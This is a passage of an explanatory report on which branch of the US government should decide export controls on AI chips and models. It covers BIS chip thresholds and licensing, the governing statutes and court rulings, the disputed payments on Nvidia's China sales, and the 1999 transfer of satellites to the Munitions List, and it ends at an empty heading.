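# Which Branch of the US Government Should Decide AI Chip and Model Export Controls

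## Who decides what in an American export control

An export control is a legal limit on sending goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign countries or persons. Governments use such limits mainly to keep weapons, and the means of making them, away from rivals. The difficult cases are dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, because banning them also reduces ordinary trade. In the United States, the Commerce Department controls dual-use items and the State Department controls arms, both under powers that Congress has delegated. Few exports need a licence. In 2019, those that did made up 0.4 per cent of American exports by value, about $6.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021).

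In 2022, the Biden administration began requiring licences to export certain advanced AI chips to China. The rules have changed repeatedly since, and people now disagree about who should be able to change them.

### What an AI chip is, and how the rules measure one

An ordinary computer processor works through a varied list of instructions, a few at a time. An AI chip has thousands of small arithmetic units that all perform the same simple operation at once, multiplying two numbers and adding a third. Only a few companies can manufacture such chips, according to ABC News's *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), and the specialised memory they need is also in short supply.

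Training an AI model takes a great many of those multiplications. A large model consists of a huge set of learned numbers called weights. Training runs text or images through the weights, measures the error in the output, adjusts each weight slightly, and repeats. Suppose a training run needs 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). Nvidia's H200, the chip at the centre of the 2026 disputes, performs at most about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At that rate, a single H200 would need some 320 years, and ten thousand would need about twelve days. Real runs take longer because chips wait for data and for one another. Quantity matters to an export control as much as quality does, because a buyer who cannot get the best chip can try to buy more of a weaker one.

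The export rules reduce a chip's power to one number, total processing performance or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes dual-use export rules and issues licences, gives the formula in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip could in theory perform each second. The 2 follows an industry habit of counting the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed on the manufacturer's datasheet. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number that the chip multiplies. The exporter adds up the scores of all the chip's processing units and, if the chip can work at several bit lengths, uses the highest score.

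A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, times the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip that does 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 600 × 8 = 4,800, as does one that does 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The Commerce rules use 4,800 as their main threshold. They cover data-centre chips that reach it, and also some less powerful ones that pack a lot of performance into a small area of silicon. The H200 is well over the threshold. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* (2026) gives its speed as 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 15,832.

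In January 2026 BIS set another TPP threshold, at 21,000, to sort licence applications for China. The MI325X, made by Nvidia's competitor AMD, has a TPP of 20,800, one per cent below the threshold. TPP is a theoretical maximum and doesn't account for how quickly a chip can fetch the numbers it has to multiply, which often limits its actual speed. BIS therefore paired the new threshold with a limit on memory speed.

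### Six decisions

A US ban on chip sales to China involves at least four decisions. A complete export control involves six, and the same people need not make all six.

1. Which items go on a list. For dual-use items BIS decides, and it enters them on the Commerce Control List. Most entries follow lists that the United States has negotiated with other governments. The main ground for the AI chip entry is regional stability, one of the grounds on which the United States acts alone. The State Department keeps a separate Munitions List for defence articles.

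2. At what technical threshold. BIS chose the 4,800 line and the 21,000 line, and it can move either by publishing a new rule.

3. For which countries and users. BIS sorts countries into groups and keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that face extra restrictions. Nationality can count as well as location: an office in a third country whose parent company sits in China faces the stricter treatment.

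4. Who gets a licence. This has two layers. BIS sets a general policy, such as a presumption of denial (the answer is no unless the applicant shows otherwise) or case-by-case review, and then officials rule on each application under it.

5. What happens in an emergency. Here the president decides. After declaring a national emergency, a president can "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" nearly all foreign economic transactions, under a statute of 1977.

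6. How an item comes off the list. BIS can delete or loosen a Commerce entry by rule. The president must tell one committee in each chamber of Congress beforehand and explain why, but the committees have no vote and the law sets no waiting period. An item can leave the Munitions List only 30 days after notice to Congress.

BIS can make several of these decisions in one document. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the 21,000 threshold, named China and Macau as the destinations, and replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and its equivalents. It also added conditions, including that a product's shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of its sales to American customers. BIS published the rule on 15 January 2026, effective the same day, without first asking for public comment.

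### Who has a say in a licence

Commerce decides licences with input from other departments. BIS has nine days to grant an application, refuse it, send it back or refer it to other departments. State, Defense and Energy may review any application. Each has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and must give a legal basis for a denial. A department that does not respond in that time is treated as having no objection.

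If the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency Operating Committee, whom the Secretary of Commerce picks, rules within 14 days. An objecting department can appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, then to a board of the four cabinet secretaries, and finally to the president. The committee of assistant secretaries and the board both decide by majority vote. The time limits listed by the Congressional Research Service add up to 90 days, but some actions pause the count and the president has no deadline. Commerce has an advantage because a department that dislikes the chair's ruling must take on the work and political risk of appealing. In 2018, Congress allowed the Operating Committee to decide a few subjects by majority vote, including commercial satellites and "emerging or foundational technology".

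Licensing figures are a weak measure of how strict the controls are. In 2019 BIS reviewed 32,993 applications for physical goods, approved about 85 per cent, denied about 1 per cent and returned the rest without action. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the denial rate is low partly because exporters can often tell which applications would fail and do not file them. BIS made the same assumption in January 2026, when it predicted that dropping the presumption of denial would bring 100 more applications a year.

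The president is the final level of appeal in this process, which itself rests on a president's executive order from 1995. A president can also make a decision before BIS writes the rule. Donald Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, with a 25 per cent payment to the government, and BIS issued its rule 38 days later, according to JD Supra, a legal publisher.

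Congress wrote the statutes behind export controls and can amend them. It can also oversee the controls through reports, notifications and hearings. A hearing can embarrass a company or an agency, but it cannot revoke a licence. On 3 December 2026 the Senate Banking Committee questioned a single witness, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, about the smuggling of American chips into China at its hearing *Protecting America's AI Advantage*.

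Courts have the smallest role. Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *War and National Defense*, exempts dual-use export controls from the ordinary law of administrative procedure, which normally requires agencies to publish draft rules for comment and lets companies sue over decisions they consider arbitrary. An exporter who loses a licence must instead appeal within the Commerce Department, where it can argue, for example, that foreign suppliers already sell a comparable product in sufficient quantity. Courts still try criminal violations, which carry up to 20 years in prison, and can hear constitutional claims, which mattered in the 1990s disputes over encryption software.

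### Two lists, two sets of obligations

The list an item is on can matter more to its maker than any single licence. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, the president designates the items on the Munitions List, and anyone in the business of making or exporting them must register with the government and pay an annual fee. Manufacturers owe the fee even if they export nothing.

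| | Commerce Control List | Munitions List |
|---|---|---|
| Department | Commerce (BIS) | State |
| Registration and yearly fee | No | Yes |
| When an export needs a licence | Depends on the item, destination, user and use; most shipments need none | Almost always, with narrow exemptions for Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia |
| Foreign product with American parts inside | Usually needs a licence for re-export if controlled American content is above 25 per cent | Needs approval for re-export whatever the proportion |
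| Notice to Congress before large sales | Generally no | Yes |

The rule on parts reaches furthest. If the president moved AI chips to the Munitions List, a foreign company that built a server around one American chip would need the State Department's approval to send it to another country. The State Department would also have to notify Congress of large sales. For most destinations, it must then wait 30 days before licensing a commercial sale of major defence equipment worth $14 million or more, or of other defence articles worth $50 million or more. For NATO members and a few other allies, the wait is 15 days and the thresholds are higher. The sale can then proceed unless Congress passes a law to stop it.

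From 2013 the Obama administration moved less sensitive military parts in the other direction, to a new section of the Commerce list called the "600 series". Between 2010 and 2018 the State Department's yearly licensing caseload fell by 56.2 per cent, while BIS processed 54.6 per cent more licences. The combined total dropped from 104,133 to 71,294, partly because the Commerce rules let exporters ship some of these parts to low-risk countries without an individual licence. Most of the parts still need a licence for every destination except Canada unless an exception applies, and the policy is to deny licences for countries under an American arms embargo. Congress also kept its right to notice of major defence equipment in the series, so moving an item to another list need not end its involvement.

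### The question in December 2026

By the first days of December 2026 Congress was close to taking some of these decisions itself. House and Senate leaders had agreed to put three chip bills into the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy law that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century, as Faisal reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). One of them would bar sales to China of chips on the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). There are three broad answers to who should decide. Under executive discretion, the president and Commerce keep all six decisions because controls "should evolve with changes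 in technology", as Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, put it in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release. The former congressman Todd Tiahrt, in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), would also keep chip limits out of the defence bill, to spare the American chip industry. Under decision by Congress, members write the thresholds and countries into statute, or vote on licences themselves. Scissors and Wong, in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (2026), want Congress to step in because, they argue, Washington is knowingly protecting loopholes that China can exploit. Under the compromise, the executive goes on deciding within limits that Congress sets, such as a ceiling on chip power or a waiting period before a licence takes effect. The pending bills mix these approaches, since they would forbid licences for the most powerful chips and let Congress review licences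 for less powerful ones.

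## What the Constitution and the statutes give each branch

Legal texts and court rulings establish which branch may make each of the six decisions, but not which branch would make them well. The law also leaves more room than the political argument suggests, since Congress could lawfully take back all six decisions or leave them all where they are. The firm legal limits mostly concern how Congress can block a decision and whether anyone can charge for a licence.

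### Commerce, export taxes and foreign affairs

The Constitution gives Congress the power to "regulate Commerce with foreign Nations" and, separately, the power to tax. An export control regulates foreign commerce, so the power belongs to Congress first, and the president has it mainly because Congress delegated it. The Export Clause limits the power to tax: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." Congress may therefore ban the sale of an American chip to China but not tax it.

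The president commands the armed forces, receives ambassadors, and makes treaties with the Senate's consent. None of these is a power over trade. Presidents who claim broader power often cite *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936), which also concerned an export control. In 1934, during the Chaco War between Bolivia and Paraguay, Congress let the president ban American arms sales to both countries if he found that a ban might help restore peace, and Franklin Roosevelt imposed one. Prosecutors then charged the Curtiss-Wright company with conspiring to sell machine guns to Bolivia. The company argued that Congress had given away its lawmaking power, but the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Justice George Sutherland wrote that Congress may leave a president more freedom in foreign affairs than at home. He also called the president the "sole organ" of the nation in its external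 relations, a phrase government lawyers have quoted ever since. The ruling did not depend on that description, because Roosevelt had acted under a resolution of Congress.

*Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) is a better guide to what happens when the branches disagree. During the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered his Commerce secretary to seize the country's steel mills before a strike could close them. No statute allowed it, and Congress had considered and rejected such a power five years earlier. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which later courts have relied on most, said that a president's power depends on what Congress has done. Presidents have the most power when Congress has authorised the act. If Congress has been silent, whether the act is lawful depends on the circumstances. Presidents who defy a statute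 have the least power, and win only if the Constitution gives the matter to them alone.

Under Jackson's test, the Commerce Department's chip rules have strong legal support because Congress told the president to control dual-use exports. If Congress banned licences for Blackwell-class chips, a president who granted one anyway would have the weakest legal support. The 1977 International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) would probably not authorize the licence, because it lets a president stop transactions but does not waive bans in other laws. A statutory chip limit would therefore bind the president unless Congress included a waiver.

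### The Export Control Reform Act, provision by provision

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gives the president very broad authority over exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country of any item under American jurisdiction, "whether by United States persons or by foreign persons", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Congress set two main aims: to restrict items that could add significantly to another country's military potential, and to further American foreign policy. It also told officials to use controls only as far as necessary, after fully considering the effect on the American economy. Congress set no performance threshold for chips, so BIS could choose 4,800 and later 21,000 without congressional approval.

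The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) has no expiry date. The Export Administration Act of 1979, which it replaced, did expire, so members of Congress had regular chances to bargain over its terms. The Commerce Department now keeps its powers under ECRA unless Congress passes a bill to change them, and the president can veto that bill.

Third, Commerce must keep licence applications and decisions from the public unless the Secretary finds that releasing them is in the national interest. It cannot withhold them from Congress, where the chair or senior minority member of a committee with jurisdiction can request any application. The committee may not publish confidential material unless the full committee decides that secrecy harms the national interest. Members may therefore know which Chinese firms applied for H200s but be unable to name them at a public hearing.

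Fourth, Congress barred any fee "in connection with" filing, processing or considering a licence application, according to the Congressional Research Service. The clause drew little attention until 2025.

The last provision is the exemption from ordinary administrative procedure, which keeps most disputes out of court. The official text on govinfo lists the sections of title 5 that do not apply, including those on public comment (553) and lawsuits against agencies (701 to 706). The 1979 Act had a similar exemption, and the National Academies Press described that act as the only major export control statute with one.

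Apart from raising constitutional claims or defending itself against penalties, a company can go to court only by arguing that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and broke a clear and specific statutory prohibition. Judges seldom accept this argument. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared it to a Hail Mary pass, a long throw that a losing American football team tries in the last seconds.

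The two other main statutes divide power differently:

| | ECRA (2018) | IEEPA (1977) | Arms Export Control Act (1976) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Dual-use items | Nearly any transaction with a foreign interest | Defence articles and services |
| What the president must do first | Nothing beyond following the statute's policy aims | Declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" | Put the item on the Munitions List |
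| Expiry | None | None for the statute; each emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it | None |
| Licence data | Secret from the public, open to committees | No rule of its own | Countries, types and quantities are public unless the president finds that release would harm the national interest |
| Charges | No fee for a licence application | No power to tax | A yearly registration fee |
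| Courts | Constitutional claims and clear breaches only | Courts can review whether an action exceeds the statute | No review of what goes on the list |
| How Congress stops a decision | A new law | A joint resolution ending the emergency, or another law | A joint resolution of disapproval, or another law |

The Arms Export Control Act (AECA) gives Congress and the public the most information. IEEPA requires the president to declare an emergency and report to Congress, but in practice this requirement has become light. Chief Justice John Roberts noted in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in force, including the first, declared during the Iranian hostage crisis in 1979. ECRA gives the executive the most freedom in everyday licensing, since it requires neither an emergency nor advance notice of individual sales.

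### Why Congress needs the president's signature to block a sale

Congress once had an easier way to check the powers it delegated. It would let the executive decide but reserve the right of one or both chambers to cancel the decision by resolution, an arrangement called a legislative veto. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a case about one man's deportation.

In 1974 an immigration judge suspended the deportation of Jagdish Chadha, who was born in Kenya and had overstayed a student visa. The law that allowed the suspension also let either chamber of Congress cancel it. The House of Representatives did so in 1975, without a debate or a recorded vote, and Chadha sued.

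Chief Justice Warren Burger concluded that the House's resolution was an act of lawmaking because it changed the legal rights of someone outside Congress. Chadha could stay in the country before the resolution and had to leave after it. The Constitution requires both chambers to pass the same text and the president to sign or veto it. Burger noted that only four provisions let one chamber act alone with the force of law: the House can impeach officials, and the Senate can try impeachments, confirm appointments and approve treaties. Cancelling a deportation ruling was not among them. The resolution was therefore invalid, both because the Senate had not passed it and because the president had never received it.

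The vote was 7–2. According to Teaching American History, Justice Byron White argued in dissent that this formalism ignored the complexity of modern government, which needs more flexibility to keep the branches in balance. White thought that if Congress has to delegate, it should be able to keep some control over the result. The pending chip bills are partly an attempt to recover that control.

A veto by both chambers solves only the first problem, because the president still has no chance to reject it. Two weeks after *Chadha*, the Court affirmed without an opinion a lower-court ruling against a two-house veto. The AECA had a two-house veto over large arms sales, and the National Emergencies Act had one for ending an emergency. In the mid-1980s, Congress replaced both with joint resolutions, which go to the president.

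The change made blocking a sale much harder. Congress once needed only a simple majority in each chamber. Now a president who wants the sale can veto the resolution, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate. A president and 34 senators can therefore preserve a sale that the rest of Congress opposes. Roberts made the same point about emergencies in *Learning Resources*, observing that on the government's reading only a veto-proof majority could restrain the president.

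*Chadha* still leaves Congress some effective tools. Congress can require notice and a waiting period before a licence takes effect, because a delay written into a statute needs no later vote. It can also forbid licences unless it approves them. H.R. 6875, a House bill, would generally do this for certain chips to China and other named countries, allowing a licence only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it and the resolution became law. This satisfies *Chadha*, since both chambers and the president take part. Supporters of a sale would have to find the votes to approve it, whereas under a resolution of disapproval its opponents have to find the votes to block it.

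### Has Congress delegated too much?

Some critics of broad delegation would go further and argue that Congress cannot lawfully give the executive this much discretion. The nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from handing its lawmaking power to another branch. Courts apply a lenient test, asking whether Congress supplied an "intelligible principle" for officials to follow. The *Harvard Law Review*'s *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) points out that the Supreme Court has only twice struck down a statute on these grounds, both times in 1935.

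In *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court declined, by six votes to three, to tighten the test for when Congress may delegate power to an agency. The case was about a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The Federal Communications Commission sets the share of revenue that telecommunications companies must pay into the fund, a share that was 25.2 per cent in late 2021. Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, argued that these payments were taxes, and that Congress must put a numerical limit on any tax that an agency sets. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, applied the ordinary test, under which Congress must make clear the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's power. Congress had told the Commission to collect a "sufficient" amount, which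 ruled out collecting too much as well as too little.

The statute in that case described the subsidised services as an "evolving level" that the Commission would revise as technology advanced. The challengers said this let the agency redefine its own job. The majority disagreed, because the Commission still had to meet the statute's other criteria each time. Similarly, BIS can change a chip threshold, but only for the purposes Congress set.

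Export controls are vulnerable in one way the telephone fund was not. A guiding principle is useful partly because courts can check whether officials followed it, and ECRA rules out most such checks. In *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected this argument from a defendant charged under the 1979 Act, partly because courts could still hear constitutional claims and claims that officials had exceeded their powers. *Curtiss-Wright* also helps the government because it allows looser delegation in foreign affairs. A nondelegation challenge to ECRA would therefore very probably fail.

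*Learning Resources* is the stronger precedent for anyone who wants to limit the president. Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and then imposed tariffs under IEEPA, which lets a president "regulate" importation. On 20 February 2026 the Court held, six to three, that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The Court read the statute narrowly and did not strike down any part of it.

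Six justices agreed on the central reasoning. IEEPA describes the president's powers with nine verbs, among them "block", "regulate" and "prohibit", and none of them refers to duties or taxes. When Congress delegates the power to tax, it does so expressly. The majority also reasoned that IEEPA applies the same verbs to imports and exports, so if "regulate" included taxing, the statute would authorise export taxes, which the Constitution forbids.

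Only three of the six, Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which a president who claims an extraordinary power must point to clear authorisation from Congress. The same three refused to make an exception to the doctrine for foreign affairs, at least for tariffs. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Learning Resources and the limits of the foreign affairs paradigm* treats that refusal as the deeper significance of the case. This slightly overstates its importance, because only three justices supported it and Roberts expressly set aside "other powers that implicate foreign affairs".

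Neither ruling threatens ordinary export licensing. IEEPA names the power to "prohibit" exportation, and ECRA directs the president to control exports, so the authorisation is very clear. *Learning Resources* matters most when the government asks for money. It would also matter if officials stretched the text, for example by treating the rental of chips over the internet as an export.

### Charging for a licence

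In 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell chips to China in return for a share of the proceeds, first 15 per cent for the H20 and then 25 per cent for the more powerful H200. Within days of the first deal, former officials told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) forbade charging for a licence.

The 15 per cent arrangement had hardly any legal form. A BIS official told the same publication that the licences did not include it as a condition. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the government had published no regulation requiring the payment. The company warned investors that a request for the money could lead to litigation. EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia Counsel Considered U.S. Government's H20 Sales Share Illegal* (2026) reports that Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in December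 2026 that Nvidia's general counsel had considered the H20 share illegal.

The administration designed the 25 per cent charge more carefully. Nvidia's H200s are made in Taiwan, and under the BIS rule of January 2026 they must pass through the United States for testing by an independent laboratory before they go to China. When they enter the country, the government collects a 25 per cent tariff under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. On this account, the charge is an import duty rather than a fee for a licence.

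This defence has some support. In 1976 the Supreme Court upheld licence fees on imported oil under Section 232, and in *Learning Resources* it acknowledged that the section covers duties. The Congressional Research Service suggests two further arguments. The tariff might fall on some chips for American use, and it would not fall on chips made in the United States and sold to China. Either point would weaken the link between the payment and the licence.

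Vivian Dong, a lawyer who works for an AI safety advocacy group, answers in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (2026) that the tariff is only formally separate from the export licence. She points out that the proclamation exempts nearly every domestic use, from data centres to research. The tariff therefore falls almost entirely on chips bound for China, which enter the United States only because BIS requires it. The Congressional Research Service raises the same concern, that the administration might be adjusting imports in order to impose a tariff, whereas Section 232 allows tariffs in order to adjust imports. No court has interpreted ECRA's fee clause, so nobody knows how far "in connection with" extends.

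Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's account strengthens the objection. According to *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026), Huang told House lawmakers on 1 December that Trump first asked for half of the proceeds, Huang offered 15 per cent, and they settled on 25. Huang described an arrangement in which Nvidia could ship its chips in return for payment. It is hard to see a rate negotiated this way as a tariff that officials set to change the volume of imports.

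The Export Clause raises a separate problem, because it binds Congress too. The Supreme Court has struck down taxes on the shipping documents for exports and on marine insurance for export cargoes because they burdened the act of exporting. It has allowed a general income tax on a company that mostly exports. It also allows a "user fee", a charge for a government service such as the use of a dock. In 1998 it struck down a charge on cargo leaving American ports even though Congress had approved it and called it a user fee, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?* The chip payments are a percentage of sales, which has little to do with what it costs BIS to process a form. The tax law scholar Erik Jensen told Fortune (2025) that he could not see how anyone could call them a user fee.

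The Export Clause argument is much stronger against the H200 deal than against the H20 deal. H20s could go from Taiwan to China without entering the United States, so they were arguably never "exported from any State". H200s go through American customs, which gave the administration an import to tax, but they then leave from the United States. If a court accepted the argument, Congress could not save the charge by amending ECRA.

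### Who could sue

A federal court will hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which means that the challenged act has injured the plaintiff and a ruling would help. The charge falls on Nvidia and AMD, but they have little reason to challenge it because the government might respond by refusing the licences.

Dong argues that many others qualify as plaintiffs. Rival chip makers such as Huawei now face new competition in China. American AI companies compete with the Chinese firms that get the chips, and American customers may wait longer or pay more for their own. The weak step in Dong's argument for these plaintiffs is the remedy. If Huawei won and the court struck down only the 25 per cent tariff, Nvidia could still ship H200s, and more cheaply, so Huawei would be worse off. A competitor gains only if the court also strikes down the licences. Dong relies on Trump's statements that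 the payment was the price of the permission, but a court would have to accept that BIS would otherwise have refused the licences.

Some plaintiffs have the opposite interest, because the charge hurts them but the licences don't. Chinese buyers are one example, though they would probably rather pay than risk losing the chips. American states could also lose money, because a state typically taxes a company on its net income multiplied by the share of its sales made in that state. If Nvidia sold $1 billion of H200s to China and absorbed the whole $250 million charge, a state with a 10 per cent tax rate and 5 per cent of Nvidia's sales would lose $1.25 million ($250 million × 0.10 × 0.05). The government could reply that without the deal Nvidia would not have made those sales, and the state would have collected no tax on them.

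In *Learning Resources*, the Supreme Court confirmed that challenges to tariffs belong in the Court of International Trade, a specialised court in New York. It turned away two small businesses that had sued elsewhere, although the same legal argument won in the companion case. A challenge to the H200 tariff would therefore probably have to start in New York, while a challenge to the BIS licensing rule would belong in an ordinary federal court. Splitting the two gives the administration some advantage, because the legal objection depends on treating them as one scheme.

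In January 2026 two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in a Delaware state court, arguing that ECRA prohibits the payments. They sought company records and did not ask the court to cancel the arrangement. The Congressional Research Service concludes that if nobody with standing sues, Congress's response may decide in practice whether the president can charge for export permission.

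## Congress moves satellites to the munitions list, 1999 to 2014

Congress has taken a listing decision away from the president before. In 1998 it passed a law that put every commercial satellite on the Munitions List, and for nearly fourteen years after the law took effect, no president could remove one. Several studies ordered by the government provide evidence of how companies, allies and rivals reacted.

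### Loral, Hughes and the Long March

A communications satellite is a dual-use item that relays television, telephone calls and data for both civilians and armed forces. Launching one abroad carries a separate risk, because the rockets that lift satellites into orbit have a lot in common with long-range missiles. Engineers who help another country fix its rockets may also improve its missiles.

In the 1990s American satellite makers often used China's Long March rockets, which were cheap. Congress had banned such launches after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989 unless the president waived the ban, and presidents regularly did. The State Department licensed satellites under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), its rules for everything on the Munitions List. Satellite makers preferred the Commerce Department's lighter rules, and in 1996 Bill Clinton finished moving commercial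 communications satellites to the Commerce list. Congress had repeatedly supported that move beforehand, as Clinton pointed out in his *Statement on Signing the Strom Thurmond National Defense Authorization Act* (1998).

In February 1996 a Long March 3B carrying Intelsat 708, a satellite built by the American company Loral, crashed just after lift-off. A review committee with members from Loral and its competitor Hughes met Chinese engineers to check their explanation of the crash. According to the official account in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), the committee disputed the explanation, named two other possible causes and recommended more tests. The Defense Department concluded that this very likely led China to the real fault, and that Loral and Hughes had committed a serious violation by providing a defence service without a licence. Loral's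 satellite division paid a $14 million fine under a consent decree, according to Milbank's *ITAR Reform a Work in Progress*.

According to this finding, China received advice on how to diagnose a failed rocket, which was a real loss for the United States. The Departments of Defense and State later argued in *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) that a country learns more from talking to American engineers than from taking a device apart. The finding does not establish how much the advice improved Chinese missiles.

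Congress then acted on allegations that had been in the press for months. The usual account, which the Air Force Research Laboratory repeats, is that Congress acted because of the Cox committee, a House select committee under the Republican Christopher Cox that investigated technology transfers to China, but the dates don't fit. The House created the committee in June 1998, Clinton signed the satellite law on 17 October 1998, and the committee published its report in May 1999, two months after the law took effect.

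The crash also happened before the Commerce Department took over licensing the last commercial satellites, and Loral and Hughes needed a State Department licence to advise on a rocket failure whichever department licensed the satellite. Because the companies broke the State Department's stricter rules, the breach was weak evidence against Commerce's more lenient ones.

### What Congress wrote

Congress stated in section 1511 of *Public Law 105-261, Strom Thurmond NDAA for FY 1999, Sections 1511-1522* that business interests must not come before national security and that satellites were sensitive enough to need the same controls as munitions. Effective 15 March 1999, section 1513 moved all satellites and related items from the Commerce list to the Munitions List. It set no performance threshold, made no exception for allies and had no expiry date.

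Section 1514 dealt more directly with what had gone wrong. For launches outside NATO and a few other allies, it required:

- a plan, approved by the Defense Department, to prevent technology from leaking
- Defense Department monitors at every stage of the launch, at the exporter's expense
- a State Department licence before any American took part in a crash investigation
- notice to Congress whenever a department issued a launch licence

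Section 1515 required a detailed justification, including the effect on jobs in each state, each time a president waived the ban on launches from China. Sections 1514 and 1515 addressed the leak of advice that had caused the alarm, and Congress could have passed them while leaving satellites on the Commerce list. Section 1513 moved satellites to the munitions list, so it also covered a sale to Canada.

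Clinton strongly opposed the transfer as unnecessary and potentially harmful to the satellite industry. He still signed the annual defence act that contained it, because a president must accept or veto a bill whole. He asked Congress to repeal the transfer before March, but it did not.

### Why no president could reverse it

Section 1513 applied "notwithstanding any other provision of law", which overrode the president's usual power to choose what goes on the Munitions List. A president who moved even an obsolete satellite back to Commerce Department control would have defied a statute, and under *Youngstown* presidential power is weakest in that position. Presidents could still change how the State Department handled applications, and Clinton ordered it to use timetables like those of Commerce as far as the law allowed.

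By 2012, according to the Departments of Defense and State, satellites and their parts were the only dual-use items that the law required officials to treat as weapons.

The rule also spread from satellites to their parts. Chao (2009), who had co-chaired a study of the space industry, told a House subcommittee that once Congress had made the satellite a munition, even a simple bolt for it became one too. People who helped draft the law had told the study group that they did not intend this. An American part in turn brought a whole foreign satellite under American control. In one example in Orrick's *Statute Authorizes Satellite Export Control Reform* (2013), a French satellite needed a State Department licence because it contained one American transponder component. Commerce's 25 per cent rule would normally have exempted a satellite with so small an American share.

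The monitoring rules were equally hard to adjust. The Departments of Defense and State described launches in Russia where the satellite maker had to provide security for the special table that had held the satellite, even after the satellite was on the rocket. Yet the law required no monitoring when American engineers and Russians discussed how to modify a Russian rocket engine. The Defense Department could monitor those discussions, but had to pay for it from its own budget.

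### What 202 companies reported

In 2006 the Defense Department ordered a study of whether export controls were hurting the space industry. The Air Force Research Laboratory led it, and BIS sent a questionnaire to 274 companies and business units. The law required them to answer, and 202 (74 per cent) did.

The companies reported losing $2.35 billion of sales to State Department licensing between 2003 and 2006, or $588 million a year. The laboratory put the loss at about 1 per cent of all American space revenue, but that revenue includes satellite television and domestic military contracts. The same companies' foreign sales were about $13.6 billion over the four years, so the reported losses equalled about 17 per cent of those sales. On goods that Commerce still licensed, companies reported losing less than $1 million, against about $210 million of licensed sales. Those were different products,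 so the comparison is only suggestive.

Complying with the rules cost the industry about $49 million a year. Small suppliers spent 6 to 8 per cent of their foreign sales on compliance, while the largest contractors spent 0.9 to 1.5 per cent. Sixteen per cent of companies said they had decided not to apply for licences in future.

Delays did more damage than refusals, which caused few of the losses. The State Department denied 67 applications in four years, about 1 per cent of the total. An American company needed a technical assistance agreement before it could discuss technical details with a foreign customer, and the average wait for one rose from 52 days in 2003 to 106 in 2006.

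The requirement to notify Congress of large sales added to the delay. One large contractor said notification took at least two months, and a subcontractor said it took six to nine, partly because officials held cases back while Congress was out of session. These are individual comments, but they are among the few direct reports of how long congressional review of licences delayed exporters.

Companies in the survey estimated their own losses, and those that wanted looser rules had a reason to estimate high. The figure also leaves out sales that companies never tried to make, which biases it somewhat low. BIS asked only about 2003 to 2006, so the answers can't show whether losses rose after 1999. Over those four years the industry's total sales rose by 44 per cent and its workforce by 22 per cent, and no company reported layoffs due to export controls.

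The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, published a second study, *Health of the U.S. Space Industrial Base*, in 2008. Young (2009), another co-chair of the study, told a House committee that the controls had harmed both national security and the industry, and had encouraged other countries to build their own satellites. The working group interviewed officials, foreign governments and companies, but it took its numbers from the 2007 survey, so its agreement with the survey isn't independent confirmation. Several members had worked for satellite or rocket companies, but the group still recommended that critical space technologies stay on the Munitions List.

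The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, later found that more than 70 per cent of the companies answering its survey had lost sales to export controls, SpaceNews reported. That figure does not measure how much they lost.

### Three measures of market share

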